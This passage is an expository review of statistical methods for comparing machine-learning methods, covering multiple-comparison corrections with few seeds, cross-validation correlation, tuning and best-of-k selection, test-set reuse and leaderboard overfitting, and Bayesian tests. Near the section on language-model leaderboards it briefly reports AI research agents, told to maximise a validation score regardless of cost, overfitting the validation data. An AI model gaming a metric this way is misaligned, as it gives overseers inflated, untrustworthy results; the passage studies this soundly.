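When a researcher compares ten methods in pairs, Bonferroni's correction divides the significance threshold by 45, the number of pairs. This makes a false positive 45 times less likely in each comparison if the test is valid, but it cuts the false positive rate of the t-test on ten repeats of cross-validation by less than half. If all ten methods were equally good, about 16 of the 45 pairs would still be significant on average. The threshold would have to be about 10⁻²⁹ to give the intended false positive rate, and a researcher who could calculate that threshold could correct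 the standard error instead.

*LocusRL* (2026) compares ways of training language models for competitive games, with three training seeds for each of four conditions and 720 evaluation games in the first batch. In one comparison, two conditions had different results in ten matched games, and all ten favoured the same condition. McNemar's test gives p = 0.002, and Holm's correction for two tests raises this only to 0.004. But all ten games came from one seed and repeated the same pair of game paths. A test that counts seeds instead of games gives p = 1. The paper reports the p-values from both tests and warns that more games do not add independent training runs.

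*Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) also applies Holm's correction to McNemar's test, treating each combination of task and seed as one pair. It acknowledges that repeated seeds on the same task may not be independent. If they are not, the test no longer controls its error rate, and Holm's correction cannot fix this.

### The smallest p-value that a few seeds can give

Treating each seed as one observation avoids the problem, but it limits how small a p-value can be. Even if one method wins on every seed, an exact sign-flip test on n paired seeds cannot give a p-value below 2/2ⁿ. The table shows how many seeds a researcher needs before any result could pass the Bonferroni threshold.

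| Number of tests | Threshold | Fewest seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.0083 | 8 |
| 24 | 0.0021 | 10 |
| 45 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 1,350 | 0.00004 | 16 |

With five seeds, a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level, because its lowest possible p-value is 0.0625. With ten seeds, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.0020, which is still above the Bonferroni threshold of about 0.0011 for 45 pairwise comparisons. Holm's procedure has the same limit because its first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can give significant results with ten seeds if at least two of the 45 comparisons have the lowest possible p-value.

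*Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports 24 tests, covering six scenarios and four performance measures, with seven seeds. It uses Wilcoxon's exact signed-rank test with Holm's correction. With seven seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 0.016, or 0.375 after the correction, so no data could have produced a significant difference. The paper says that seven seeds were its fixed computing budget and does not claim adequate power. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure could have found differences, but only if at least eight of the 24 comparisons had each favoured one side on every seed.

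*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) uses eight seeds and six tests, so its smallest possible p-value, 0.0078, is just below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083. The next smallest is 0.0156, so a comparison misses the threshold if even one seed goes the other way. The paper notes that comparisons with very different effect sizes can also get identical p-values. For example, a method that wins by 0.1 points on all eight seeds gets the same p-value as one that wins by ten.

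Unlike a sign-flip test, a t-test has no minimum p-value set by the number of runs. *RLHarness* (2026), which trains models on long reasoning tasks with text and images, makes 24 comparisons, each based on ten matched runs. The largest gain, 14.75 points, has p = 0.00007 after Holm's correction. With a sign-flip test, the corrected value could not have been below 0.047. The t-test can give a smaller value because it assumes that the differences are normally distributed even far out in the tails, where ten runs provide almost no evidence. Here the average gain is more than three times the standard deviation between runs, so the conclusion hardly depends on that assumption. The assumption matters much more for a result that barely passes a threshold of 0.001, especially if one of the methods occasionally fails badly.

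A test on run scores followed by a correction can still find most differences when they are large. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) compares a reinforcement-learning method with three baselines in ten environments, with ten runs of each method. It reports significant gains in 28 of 30 comparisons, using Welch's t-test and Holm's correction. It applies the correction separately to each baseline's ten comparisons, so the chance of at least one false finding among the 30 could be as high as 15 per cent.

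### What a joint correction has to know

Holm's guarantee holds however the tests are related. Researchers can therefore account for run-to-run variance by applying a valid test to the run scores for each pair of methods, then using Holm's procedure to correct the results. The weakness of this approach is that it allows for the worst possible relationship between the tests. To set a less strict threshold safely, researchers have to know how the score differences vary together.

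Part of that relationship comes from shared baselines. Let vᵢ be the variance of method i's average score, and suppose that the methods' errors are unrelated. The correlation between the difference i − j and the difference i − k is then

vᵢ / √[(vᵢ + vⱼ)(vᵢ + vₖ)].

If all three variances are equal, the correlation is 0.5. If the shared method i is an unstable baseline with nine times the variance of the others, the correlation is 0.9, so one unlucky set of baseline runs makes every new method look good. If the baseline has a ninth of the others' variance, the correlation is 0.1 and the comparisons are nearly independent.

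Shared items and seeds add further correlations. With R runs of each method on the same M items, the variances and covariances of the methods' averages form a matrix

Σ = Σ_run / R + Σ_item / M + Σ_run×item / (R × M).

This extends the earlier formula for one method. The diagonal of Σ_run contains each method's run-to-run variance, and the off-diagonal entries are zero unless the methods share seeds or a pretrained model. Σ_item has large entries everywhere because hard items are hard for most methods. If the claim also covers new training data, the covariance matrix needs another term, and repeatedly splitting one dataset cannot make that term arbitrarily small.

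A full correction would estimate Σ, or approximate it by resampling, and then find the cut-off that the largest standardised difference would exceed in 5 per cent of experiments if the methods were equal. Each existing procedure does part of this.

| Procedure | Variation it includes | Variation it omits | Evidence for three to ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on run scores for each pair, then Holm | Runs | New items, new training data | Guarantee holds if each p-value is valid |
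| Corrected t-test for each pair, then Benjamini-Hochberg | Training data and items | Any stage trained only once | Depends on an assumed correlation |
| ANOVA and Tukey's test on cross-validation scores | Splits, as if independent | Correlation between splits | Error rate too high for any number |
| Resampling the largest difference | Usually items | Usually runs | Simulations cover items, not runs |
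| Reality check, model confidence set | Usually time periods or items | Usually runs | Theory needs many observations |
| Cross-validation with confidence | Held-out items | Seeds | Theory needs many items |

### A separate test for each pair

The smallest p-value a sign-flip test can give depends on the number of paired replicates. *Probe with Participation Trophies*, the study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, uses four to 32 seeds per condition. A sign-flip test on its 16 paired replicates could give a p-value as low as 0.00003, but a test on four seeds could not go below 0.125.

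The sign-flip test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, a gain is as likely as a loss of the same size. Random rewards may violate this assumption. At one checkpoint, accuracy rose by an average of 26.8 points, mostly because four of eight runs rose from 13.5 per cent to between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent. If a few runs gain a lot while most lose a little, the test can reject the null hypothesis even when the true average gain is zero.

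Cross-validation needs a different pairwise test. In *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot*, Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues (2026) compared how well large pretrained models and simple correlations between brain regions predicted people's cognitive scores from brain scans. They used 20 repeats of 10-fold cross-validation, the corrected resampled t-test and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. With 200 test scores per method, an ordinary t-test would have had a standard error 4.8 times too small, under the usual assumption about how correlated those scores are. The corrected test at least approximately avoids this error.

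On one dataset, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.39 with the simple approach and at most 0.05 with a pretrained model called BrainLM, a gap too large for the choice of test to explain. The same paper reports that BrainLM predicts worse at 650 million parameters than at 111 million, but it compares only one pretrained model of each size. The 200 scores therefore show how these two models perform on different groups of people, but not whether the smaller model would still do better after another pretraining run. A multiple-comparison correction cannot account for variance between pretraining runs, even if its p-values are valid for the two existing models.

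*Beyond Differences* (2026), which compares methods for estimating the effects of treatments, replaces the guessed correlation in the corrected t-test with an estimate. The paper measures what share of the variance between seeds comes from the draw of test data by bootstrapping the test set while keeping the predictions fixed. It multiplies that share by the overlap between test sets and the remaining share by the overlap between training sets. The test draw accounts for a median of 88 per cent of the variance on one of its two performance measures and 70 per cent on the other, so on real data more seeds would help little. The differences the test can detect are limited by the number of converters in the evaluation sample, meaning people who took the action that the treatment was meant to encourage.

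### Analysis of variance on all methods at once

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) uses a single statistical model for all the methods. Guidelines published in 2025 for machine learning in small-molecule drug discovery recommend repeated-measures ANOVA on cross-validation scores, followed by Tukey's test. The ANOVA model gives each split its own effect, which removes variation caused by some splits being easier or harder for every method. Tukey's test then compares the methods in pairs and accounts for all the differences coming from the same set of averages.

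Neither step accounts for the correlation between splits. Under Nadeau and Bengio's assumption, treating all 25 scores from five repeats of 5-fold cross-validation as independent makes the standard error about 2.7 times too small. With ten equally good methods, Tukey's test would then give a false positive for a given pair about 24 per cent of the time, and for at least one pair about 97 per cent of the time, compared with its intended family-wise error rate of 5 per cent.

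An obvious repair is to put Nadeau and Bengio's factor into Tukey's cut-off, so that two averages must differ by at least

q × s × √(1/n + n_te/n_tr),

where s is the residual standard deviation from the ANOVA. This would restore roughly the right amount of variance, but it also inherits the guessed correlation, and it would need simulations of its own before anyone relied on it.

With independent runs on fixed data, the method is sound as long as the run-to-run variances are similar. Ferro and Sanderson use the same two-way layout for search systems, with topics in place of seeds. They add that researchers should not wait for a significant overall ANOVA before using Tukey's test, because the test controls the family-wise error rate by itself.

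Tukey's test is unreliable when variances are unequal because it uses one estimate of spread for every method. Suppose that eight of ten methods have a standard deviation of 0.2 points between runs and the other two have one of 1 point, with five runs each. The pooled standard deviation is 0.48 points, so the standard error for comparing the two unstable methods is about half what it should be. If those two are equally good, the test finds a difference between them more than 10 per cent of the time, while differences between the stable methods must be larger than necessary to count as significant. The Games-Howell test avoids this by using Tukey's cut-off with a separate Welch standard error for each pair, although its error rate can be somewhat too high with very few runs.

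ANOVA can include items as well. According to Williams, a group in Toronto did this in 1996 in a project called DELVE. They trained two methods on several independent training sets, scored them on a common test set, and treated both training sets and items as random. With I training sets and J items, the variance of the average difference in such a design is estimated by

(MS_train + MS_item − MS_residual) / (I × J),

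where the mean squares MS measure the spread between training sets, between items and in what remains. Each retraining uses new data and new random choices, so the estimate covers both. The design was therefore available thirty years ago for two methods at a time. It requires enough data for separate training sets, which few researchers have.

### Resampling the largest difference

Westfall and Young, and later Romano and Wolf, developed procedures that learn the relationship between tests from the data. In outline, they work like this:

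1. Compute a test statistic for every pair of methods.
2. Resample the observations in a way that makes the null hypotheses true, keeping all the methods' scores for the same observation together.
3. Recompute every statistic and record the largest.
4. Repeat many times, and use the value that the largest statistic exceeds in 5 per cent of the resamples as the cut-off.
5. Set aside the pairs that exceed it and repeat the procedure for the rest.

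If the comparisons are strongly related, the largest of 45 statistics is not much larger than a typical one, and the cut-off is lower than Bonferroni's.

Arawjo compared eleven ways of handling multiple tests in simulated evaluations of 3 to 20 systems, checking whether each one kept the family-wise error rate below 5 per cent and how often it showed the best system to be better than every other. The table gives the averages for scores between 0 and 1.

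| Correction | Family-wise error rate (%) | Best system identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemenyi | 1.9 | 36.4 |
| Bonferroni | 3.1 | 39.3 |
| Holm | 3.1 | 40.5 |
| Shaffer | 3.1 | 41.6 |
| Romano-Wolf | 4.0 | 41.5 |
| Westfall-Young | 4.9 | 41.6 |

Resampling gained only about one percentage point over Holm's procedure, and Shaffer's procedure did equally well without it. Shaffer's is a version of Holm's that rules out logically impossible combinations of true and false null hypotheses. With four methods, for example, once one of the six pairs differs, at most three of the other null hypotheses can be true, so the next threshold is 0.05/3 instead of 0.05/5.

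The observations in these simulations are test items, and each system has one set of answers. On real right-or-wrong answers, the Romano-Wolf procedure had an error rate of 7.8 per cent with ten items and 3.1 per cent with 20. Arawjo recommends it only with 30 or more items and leaves validating methods for repeated runs to later work. Very few training experiments have 30 runs per method.

Resampling could nevertheless be especially useful with few seeds, because it greatly eases the limit on how small a corrected p-value can be. Suppose that ten methods share ten seeds. For each seed, the researcher either flips the signs of all 45 pairwise differences or leaves them all unchanged. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, each with its own largest t statistic. The corrected p-value for a pair is the share of patterns whose largest statistic is at least as big as the pair's own, and it can be as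 low as 2/1,024, or 0.002. Separate sign-flip tests with Bonferroni's correction cannot give less than 45 × 2/1,024, or 0.088. With joint flipping, six seeds can be enough for significance at the 0.05 level, however many pairs there are.

This approach requires a stronger assumption, that under the null hypothesis the whole set of differences is as likely to occur with all its signs reversed. Rare training failures violate this assumption because they produce very low scores without any matching high ones. The lower limit on p also doesn't measure power, and a test with six seeds will still miss most small differences.

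To generalise to new items as well, a researcher could extend the two-level bootstrap in the same way, by resampling runs and items together and recording the largest difference over all pairs of methods. This comes closest to the full correction for fixed training data. But Sellam and colleagues developed the bootstrap for two methods at a time, and Knopov and Shvai also tested it with two. They found its intervals too narrow with very few runs, which is likely to matter more for the largest of 45 differences because the cut-off lies further out in the tail.

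### Finding the methods that could be the best

In many papers, researchers need to know only which methods could be the best, which takes fewer comparisons than testing every pair. White's reality check, from economic forecasting, tests whether the best of many candidates beats a benchmark. The researcher resamples the observations, records the largest average advantage over the benchmark each time, and compares the best candidate's actual advantage with the recorded values. This accounts for the luck involved in picking the best of many candidates.

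The model confidence set of Hansen and colleagues does not use a benchmark. As Williams describes it, the researcher starts with all the methods and tests whether they perform equally well. If the test rejects equality, the researcher removes one method, usually the worst, and tests the rest again, until the test no longer rejects. The remaining set should contain the best method with 95 per cent confidence. The repeated tests need no stricter threshold, provided that every method removed is inferior until only equally good methods remain. The best method can then be removed only if the test falsely rejects equality at that stage, which has a probability of 5 per cent.

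The four methods from the previous section (W, X, Y and Z, in order of increasing accuracy) show how this works with run scores. An F-test of the equality of all four gives F = 4.9, above the cut-off of 2.9, so W drops out. For the other three, F is 3.7 and the cut-off is 3.5, so X drops out too. Y and Z differ by only 0.07 points and both stay, so either could be the best. Holm's procedure could not show that X is worse than Z, because it also had to correct for the other comparisons.

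This version accounts for run-to-run variance because its observations are runs. In the original setting, the observations are usually forecasts over time. The procedure bootstraps the observations, which works well only when there are many of them. With a handful of runs, an F-test is safer, though it assumes that scores are normally distributed with equal variances.

Lei's cross-validation with confidence also produces a set of candidates. For each candidate, it tests whether any rival has a lower expected error by comparing the largest standardised difference in held-out errors with a bootstrap distribution. The bootstrap resamples items, and the theory relies on there being many of them. The procedure does not retrain methods with new seeds, so a method can stay in the set just because it was lucky in training.

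### How much is missing

Radiologists use a type of analysis that could account for variation across both training runs and test items. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several radiologists read the same scans using different imaging techniques, and the analysis treats both readers and scans as random. Knopov and Shvai point out that training runs correspond to readers and test items to scans. Statisticians published two versions of the analysis in 1992 and 1995 and later added power and sample-size calculations. However, a reader normally uses every technique, whereas a training run belongs to one method. Machine-learning researchers would therefore need a design in which each reader uses only one technique, and they would also need to correct for the number of pairs compared.

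Some corrections do account for run-to-run variance, but none of the work described here validates a joint procedure for many methods with three to ten runs each that allows for unequal run-to-run variances, shared items and new training data together. Williams mentions a hierarchical model that would estimate all the methods' effects jointly, but leaves it to future work and recommends comparing each method with a reference instead.

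For most papers the gap matters little. In Arawjo's simulations, joint resampling was barely more powerful than Holm's procedure, and Holm's guarantee holds however the comparisons are related. A researcher with ten runs per method can use Welch's t-test for each pair and correct the results with Holm's procedure. The results then apply to new runs on the same training data and test items. The gap matters much more for exact tests with six to ten seeds, where correcting separate tests can make significance impossible but joint sign-flipping would not. With five seeds or fewer, even joint sign-flipping cannot produce a p-value as low as 0.05, so the researcher has to assume a distribution for the scores or train more models.

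## Comparisons that nobody counts

Researchers can't correct for multiple comparisons without knowing how many they made. A results table may list ten methods, but the researchers probably tried dozens of settings for some of them, and may have kept the best of several checkpoints or seeds. Other groups may have tested their own models on the same public test set for years. Each choice can raise a score by luck, and researchers rarely count any of them as tests.

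### What the best of several runs is worth

If a method's scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of k runs will on average exceed the mean by a multiple of the standard deviation that depends only on k. The last column assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

| Runs tried (k) | Average lead of the best run (standard deviations) | Average lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
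| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

Suppose two methods are equally good, and one group reports the best of ten runs while another reports its method's true average. The first group will report the higher score in about 999 of 1,000 experiments, and will lead by more than half a point in 82 per cent of experiments. If the second group instead reports a single run, the first group will report the higher score 91 per cent of the time.

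For Jordan's fully trained image classifiers, nearly all of the best run's lead over other runs was luck with the test items. When fine-tuning is unstable, though, the best run may be a better model, and anyone who needs one good model should keep it. Its score still isn't evidence for the method, because researchers could also have picked the rival method's best run. Yuan and Zobel add that some researchers choose seeds to optimise performance.

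Choosing among saved checkpoints has the same effect, but it is smaller for the same number of choices because checkpoints from one run are similar to each other.

### Unequal tuning

Trying different settings, such as learning rates, also gives a researcher many chances to get lucky. If a researcher tries 100 equally good settings for a new method and five for the baseline, the table implies that luck alone gives the new method an average advantage of 0.67 points. More tuning also finds settings that really are better, which increases the advantage.

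In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure the luck. They used eight model designs on each of five tasks and repeated every experiment 30 times with a new split of the data. Each time, they tried 30 random settings and compared the model that did best on validation data with the one that did best on the test set. The table shows how much higher the model chosen on the test set scored there, and how many of the eight designs moved up the ranking as a result.

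| Task | Inflation (points) | Designs that rise if only they tune on the test set | Designs that rise if all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.7 to 1.6 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | 1.3 to 2.8 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1.0 to 1.6 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 4 | 1 |

Fregonara and colleagues note that the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between repetitions in 35 of 40 cases. That comparison makes the inflation look more harmless than it is, because averaging over runs reduces random variation but not inflation. When a researcher averages 30 runs, an inflation of half a standard deviation is nearly three standard errors.

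More reassuringly, they found that tuning on the test set hardly changes the ranking of designs if everyone does it. But every design in their experiment got 30 attempts with randomly chosen settings, whereas papers often tune the new method more than the baseline, and people who tune by hand learn from earlier scores.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by giving each method the same tuning budget and choosing settings on validation data. They can then retrain with new seeds and report the average score on test data they have not used before.

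### Why an exact count may not help

Researchers can't apply the Bonferroni correction if nobody recorded the abandoned experiments or knows how many other groups used the test set. Even an exact count of the attempts is not enough when each attempt depends on earlier results.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a competition leaderboard. A participant submits random guesses for a set of yes/no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50 per cent, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept submission is, by luck, slightly better than chance on these particular questions, and the vote combines those small advantages into a higher score.

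With 4,000 test items and 1,000 random submissions, the combined answers should score about 61 per cent, although their accuracy on new items is 50 per cent. The best single random submission would score only about 52.6 per cent. With Bonferroni's correction for all 1,001 submissions, any score above about 53 per cent would count as better than guessing, so the combined answers would pass easily.

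The correction fails because the participant designed the last submission using the earlier scores. A valid correction would have to cover every submission the participant might have made if the scores had been different. With 1,000 yes/no answers, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers. A Bonferroni-style bound that covers them all is valid but useless, since it allows an error of nearly 30 points.

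An analyst can make the same mistake unintentionally. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst working with 10,000 random features and random labels. The analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in both the training data and a holdout set (data set aside for checking). A classifier built from 500 of these features scored over 63 per cent on the same holdout set, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50 per cent.

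### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Two proposed remedies restrict what researchers learn from the test data. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues works through an algorithm called Thresholdout:

1. The researcher develops a model using the training data and submits it.
2. The algorithm compares the model's scores on the training and holdout sets.
3. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, it returns the training score. The researcher learns only that the two roughly agree.
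4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold. In the experiment with random labels, the algorithm prevented the overfitting. In theory, the number of models it can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number that may overfit grows less than quadratically. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) criticises this limit on overfitting models and proposes an alternative for confirming hypotheses before publication. The limit could matter for neural networks, which often fit their training data almost perfectly and would reach it quickly. The guarantee also holds if the algorithm uses another estimate instead of the training score, such as a score on separate validation data.

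Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards, where only the best score so far has to be accurate. In terms of accuracy, its rule is:

1. Choose a step size η, such as one point, and start with no best score.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden test set.
3. If it beats the current best by more than η, publish its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

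A participant who submits random guesses now learns almost nothing, because few guesses beat the record by a full step. The record can rise only about 1/η times, which greatly reduces the number of possible histories and lets Blum and Hardt apply a Bonferroni-style bound to all of them. With k submissions and n test items, the error is at most of the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/3), whereas the attack on an ordinary leaderboard produces an error of the order of √(k/n).

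They also give a version with no step size to choose, in which a submission must beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the paired difference between them. This is a lenient test, with a significance level of roughly 0.15, and they describe it as a heuristic.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, calculate the margin of error that comes with such a guarantee. In their version, the researcher learns only whether each model improved on the best so far. With 5,000 items, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement, which could have come from any of 14 million histories. A margin this wide is enough to rule out a record of progress that is largely imaginary, but not to confirm a half-point gain.

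The Ladder has other weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if one participant holds several accounts, the test set has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a real competition, the Ladder gave almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard. It therefore did no harm there, but there was little overfitting to prevent.

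### Reuse did less harm than feared

By 2019, researchers had used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet intensively for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

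Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If the gains had come from adapting to the old test items, they should have been smaller on the new set. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder.

This evidence is strong for broad progress but weaker for small differences. On the new ImageNet images, the model that had been first fell to third and the one that had been fourth rose to first. They had been 0.4 points apart on the original images, and both scored 72.2 per cent on the new ones.

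Competitions on the Kaggle platform allow a cleaner test, because they usually split the test set at random into a public part, which participants are scored on during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions and found little overfitting. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most exceptions had very small test sets or a non-random split.

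Individual teams can still overfit. In a physics competition to detect the Higgs boson, one team led the public ranking but finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

Blum and Hardt suggest that the damage is often small because researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the best result are unknowingly following something like the Ladder. But the studies of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Kaggle are now old, and they cover classification rather than today's language-model leaderboards.

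### Language-model leaderboards

Leaderboards for language models often report scores on many tasks. A model that doesn't have the highest total may still be the best on some combination of tasks, so many more submissions reveal something about the test data. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that this weakens the Ladder's protection. When the number of tasks is fixed, the required test set size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it does without adaptive choices. Once the number of tasks is proportional to that logarithm, the required size grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

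They also attacked four real benchmarks with five to ten tasks each. They first submitted programs that sent each question at random to one of two language models, then combined the successful ones by majority vote. In 49 per cent of trials on average, the final program ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data when the leaderboard revealed only new records in the total score. The figure was 95 per cent when the leaderboard also showed the task scores of any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task.

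These attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

Selection can also happen before a score becomes public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes. Developers who can test several versions privately and withdraw the weaker scores are reporting the best of k scores. In an experiment on Arena, submitting identical copies of one model was enough to get a higher score, and submitting different versions increased the gain.

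Bertran and colleagues report more reassuring evidence from AI agents that do machine-learning research. On eight tasks, agents that were told only whether each model was an improvement did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. A new agent with no access to the validation data could largely reproduce the results from instructions of at most 32 tokens. Good strategies therefore seem to depend on very little information about the particular validation items.

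The result changed when the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the held-out result. Those gains disappeared when a new agent tried to reproduce them from short instructions.

### Measuring what happens when nothing has changed

When nobody can count the comparisons, researchers can sometimes run the whole procedure on a case with no real effect. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains* for self-improvement, in which a language model trains on its own answers. Studies of self-improvement increasingly track which individual problems a model starts or stops solving, so one evaluation contains dozens or hundreds of comparisons.

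Under a common rule, a model has gained a new ability if it failed a problem in every attempt before training and solves it at least once afterwards. Xu and colleagues evaluated the same untrained model twice, with 128 attempts at each of 60 competition mathematics problems. In the second evaluation, the model solved 7 of the 25 problems (28 per cent) it had failed in the first, which the rule would count as gains.

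Requiring two correct answers instead of one removed all seven false gains. Each of their training experiments had begun by evaluating the same untrained model, so they already had eleven such evaluations to compare. Across all 110 ordered pairs, the stricter rule still found false gains in 5.8 per cent of cases. They estimate that measuring this rate reliably takes about nine evaluations.

They therefore pooled the untrained model's 1,408 attempts at each problem and compared them with the attempts after training, using Fisher's exact test and controlling the false discovery rate. To check the method, they tested each of the eleven untrained evaluations against the others and found no gains in any of them.

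This null measures only the variation in a fixed model's answers, so they also repeated the training with three seeds. Training on a stronger model's answers improved results on 36, 37 and 33 of the 60 problems. Training on the model's own majority-vote answers improved results on 19, 4 and 4, so a study that used only the first seed would have reported almost five times as many improvements as one that used either of the other seeds.

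## Bayesian comparison and its limits

Unlike the tests and corrections described so far, a Bayesian analysis assigns a probability to every possible size of the true difference. The researcher can then state the probability that B is better than A, or better by more than one point.

The analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each size of difference was before the experiment. The likelihood is the probability of the observed scores for each possible true difference μ. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior distribution:

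p(μ | scores) ∝ p(scores | μ) × p(μ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

### The Bayesian correlated t-test

Benavoli and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of the corrected t-test for cross-validation results on one dataset. It models the n differences in score as

x = 1μ + v, with v ~ MVN(0, Σ).

Here 1 is a column of ones and v is noise from a multivariate normal distribution. The covariance matrix Σ has σ² on its diagonal and ρσ² everywhere else, so every pair of splits has correlation ρ. We cannot estimate ρ from the scores, because its maximum-likelihood estimate is zero whatever the data are. The test therefore uses Nadeau and Bengio's guess that ρ equals the share of the data in each test set.

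If the prior is flat, meaning that it favours no size of difference, the posterior for μ is a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Its centre is the observed mean difference, and its scale is the corrected standard error. These are the same numbers as in the frequentist test. For example, when B is ahead in the observed results, the posterior probability that A is really better is half the two-sided p-value.

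The researcher also chooses a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. Benavoli and colleagues use ±1 percentage point for accuracy. The region divides the posterior into three parts: A better by more than a point, the two practically equivalent, and B better by more than a point. The researcher draws a conclusion if one part holds more than 95 per cent of the probability. This threshold makes sense if a wrong conclusion is 20 times as bad as no conclusion, and a different ratio would give a different threshold.

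In the earlier cross-validation example, B led by 0.5 points with a corrected standard error of 0.52, and p was 0.34. The posterior probability that B is better by any amount is 83 per cent. About 83 per cent of the posterior also lies within ±1 point, with 17 per cent above that region and 0.2 per cent below it. The two 83 per cent figures match because the lead of 0.5 is midway between 0 and 1. None of the three regions contains 95 per cent of the posterior, so the comparison is undecided.

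The posterior can distinguish cases with similar p-values. On the two datasets where Benavoli and colleagues got p-values of 0.62 and 0.60, the mean differences imply probabilities of equivalence of about 91 and 68 per cent. Neither probability is high enough for a conclusion, but the first is much closer.

They also compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 datasets, for a total of 540 comparisons. The corrected t-test found 199 significant differences. Of these, the Bayesian test found a practical difference in 142 and equivalence in six, and was inconclusive in 51. It also found equivalence in 74 of the 341 comparisons that were not significant, so it reached 222 conclusions in all. More than half of the 80 findings of equivalence came from one pair, a decision-tree method and a slightly modified version of it.

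Most of the benefit here comes from using a region of practical equivalence rather than from Bayes' rule. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that B is better by more than a point is one minus the p-value from a one-sided test of that claim. A researcher who combined such tests with a frequentist equivalence test would have reached nearly the same conclusions.

### A wrong variance gives a wrong posterior

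Suppose the researcher had treated the 100 cross-validation differences as independent and used the naive standard error of 0.15.

| Standard error | A better by over 1 point (%) | Equivalent (%) | B better by over 1 point (%) | B better at all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 (corrected) | 0.2 | 83 | 17 | 83 |
| 0.15 (naive) | 0 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 |

The researcher would now be almost certain that B is better and that its advantage is too small to matter. Neither conclusion has enough support, because a likelihood that treats overlapping splits as independent makes the posterior too narrow, and Bayes' rule does not correct a wrong likelihood.

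The same thing could have happened with real data. Williams also recommends Bayesian tests and applied one to the mouse videos, where he had reduced 20,343 test items to 176 observations. He compared logistic regression with three other classifiers on the logarithm of the probability each assigned to the correct answer.

That score has no obvious margin, so Williams set the region to ±0.1 standard deviations of the paired differences. This default comes from a convention that an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small. When he compared logistic regression with a small neural network, he found a 66 per cent probability of equivalence and a 33 per cent probability that logistic regression was practically better, which left the comparison undecided. With the same mean and standard deviation but 20,343 observations treated as independent, the probability of equivalence would have been over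 99.9 per cent.

Another of Williams's comparisons shows how much the result depends on the score. The probability that logistic regression was practically better than a support vector machine rounded to 100 per cent. But the raw outputs of support vector machines are poor estimates of probability. After Williams rescaled every classifier's outputs to improve them, none of the three comparisons was conclusive. The first posterior was correct for the raw outputs, but few users would want to compare those.

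### Many datasets in one model

To compare two methods across datasets, Benavoli and colleagues put all the cross-validation results into a hierarchical model, which has one level for the scores within a dataset and another for the differences between datasets:

xᵢ ~ MVN(1μᵢ, Σᵢ)

μ₁, …, μ_q ~ Student(μ₀, σ₀, ν)

σ₁, …, σ_q ~ Uniform(0, σ̄)

On dataset i, the differences xᵢ vary around a true difference μᵢ with standard deviation σᵢ, which enters the covariance matrix Σᵢ. The q true differences come from a shared distribution with centre μ₀ and spread σ₀, and ν controls how often unusual datasets occur. The limit σ̄ is a generous upper bound on σᵢ. The remaining parameters have broad priors.

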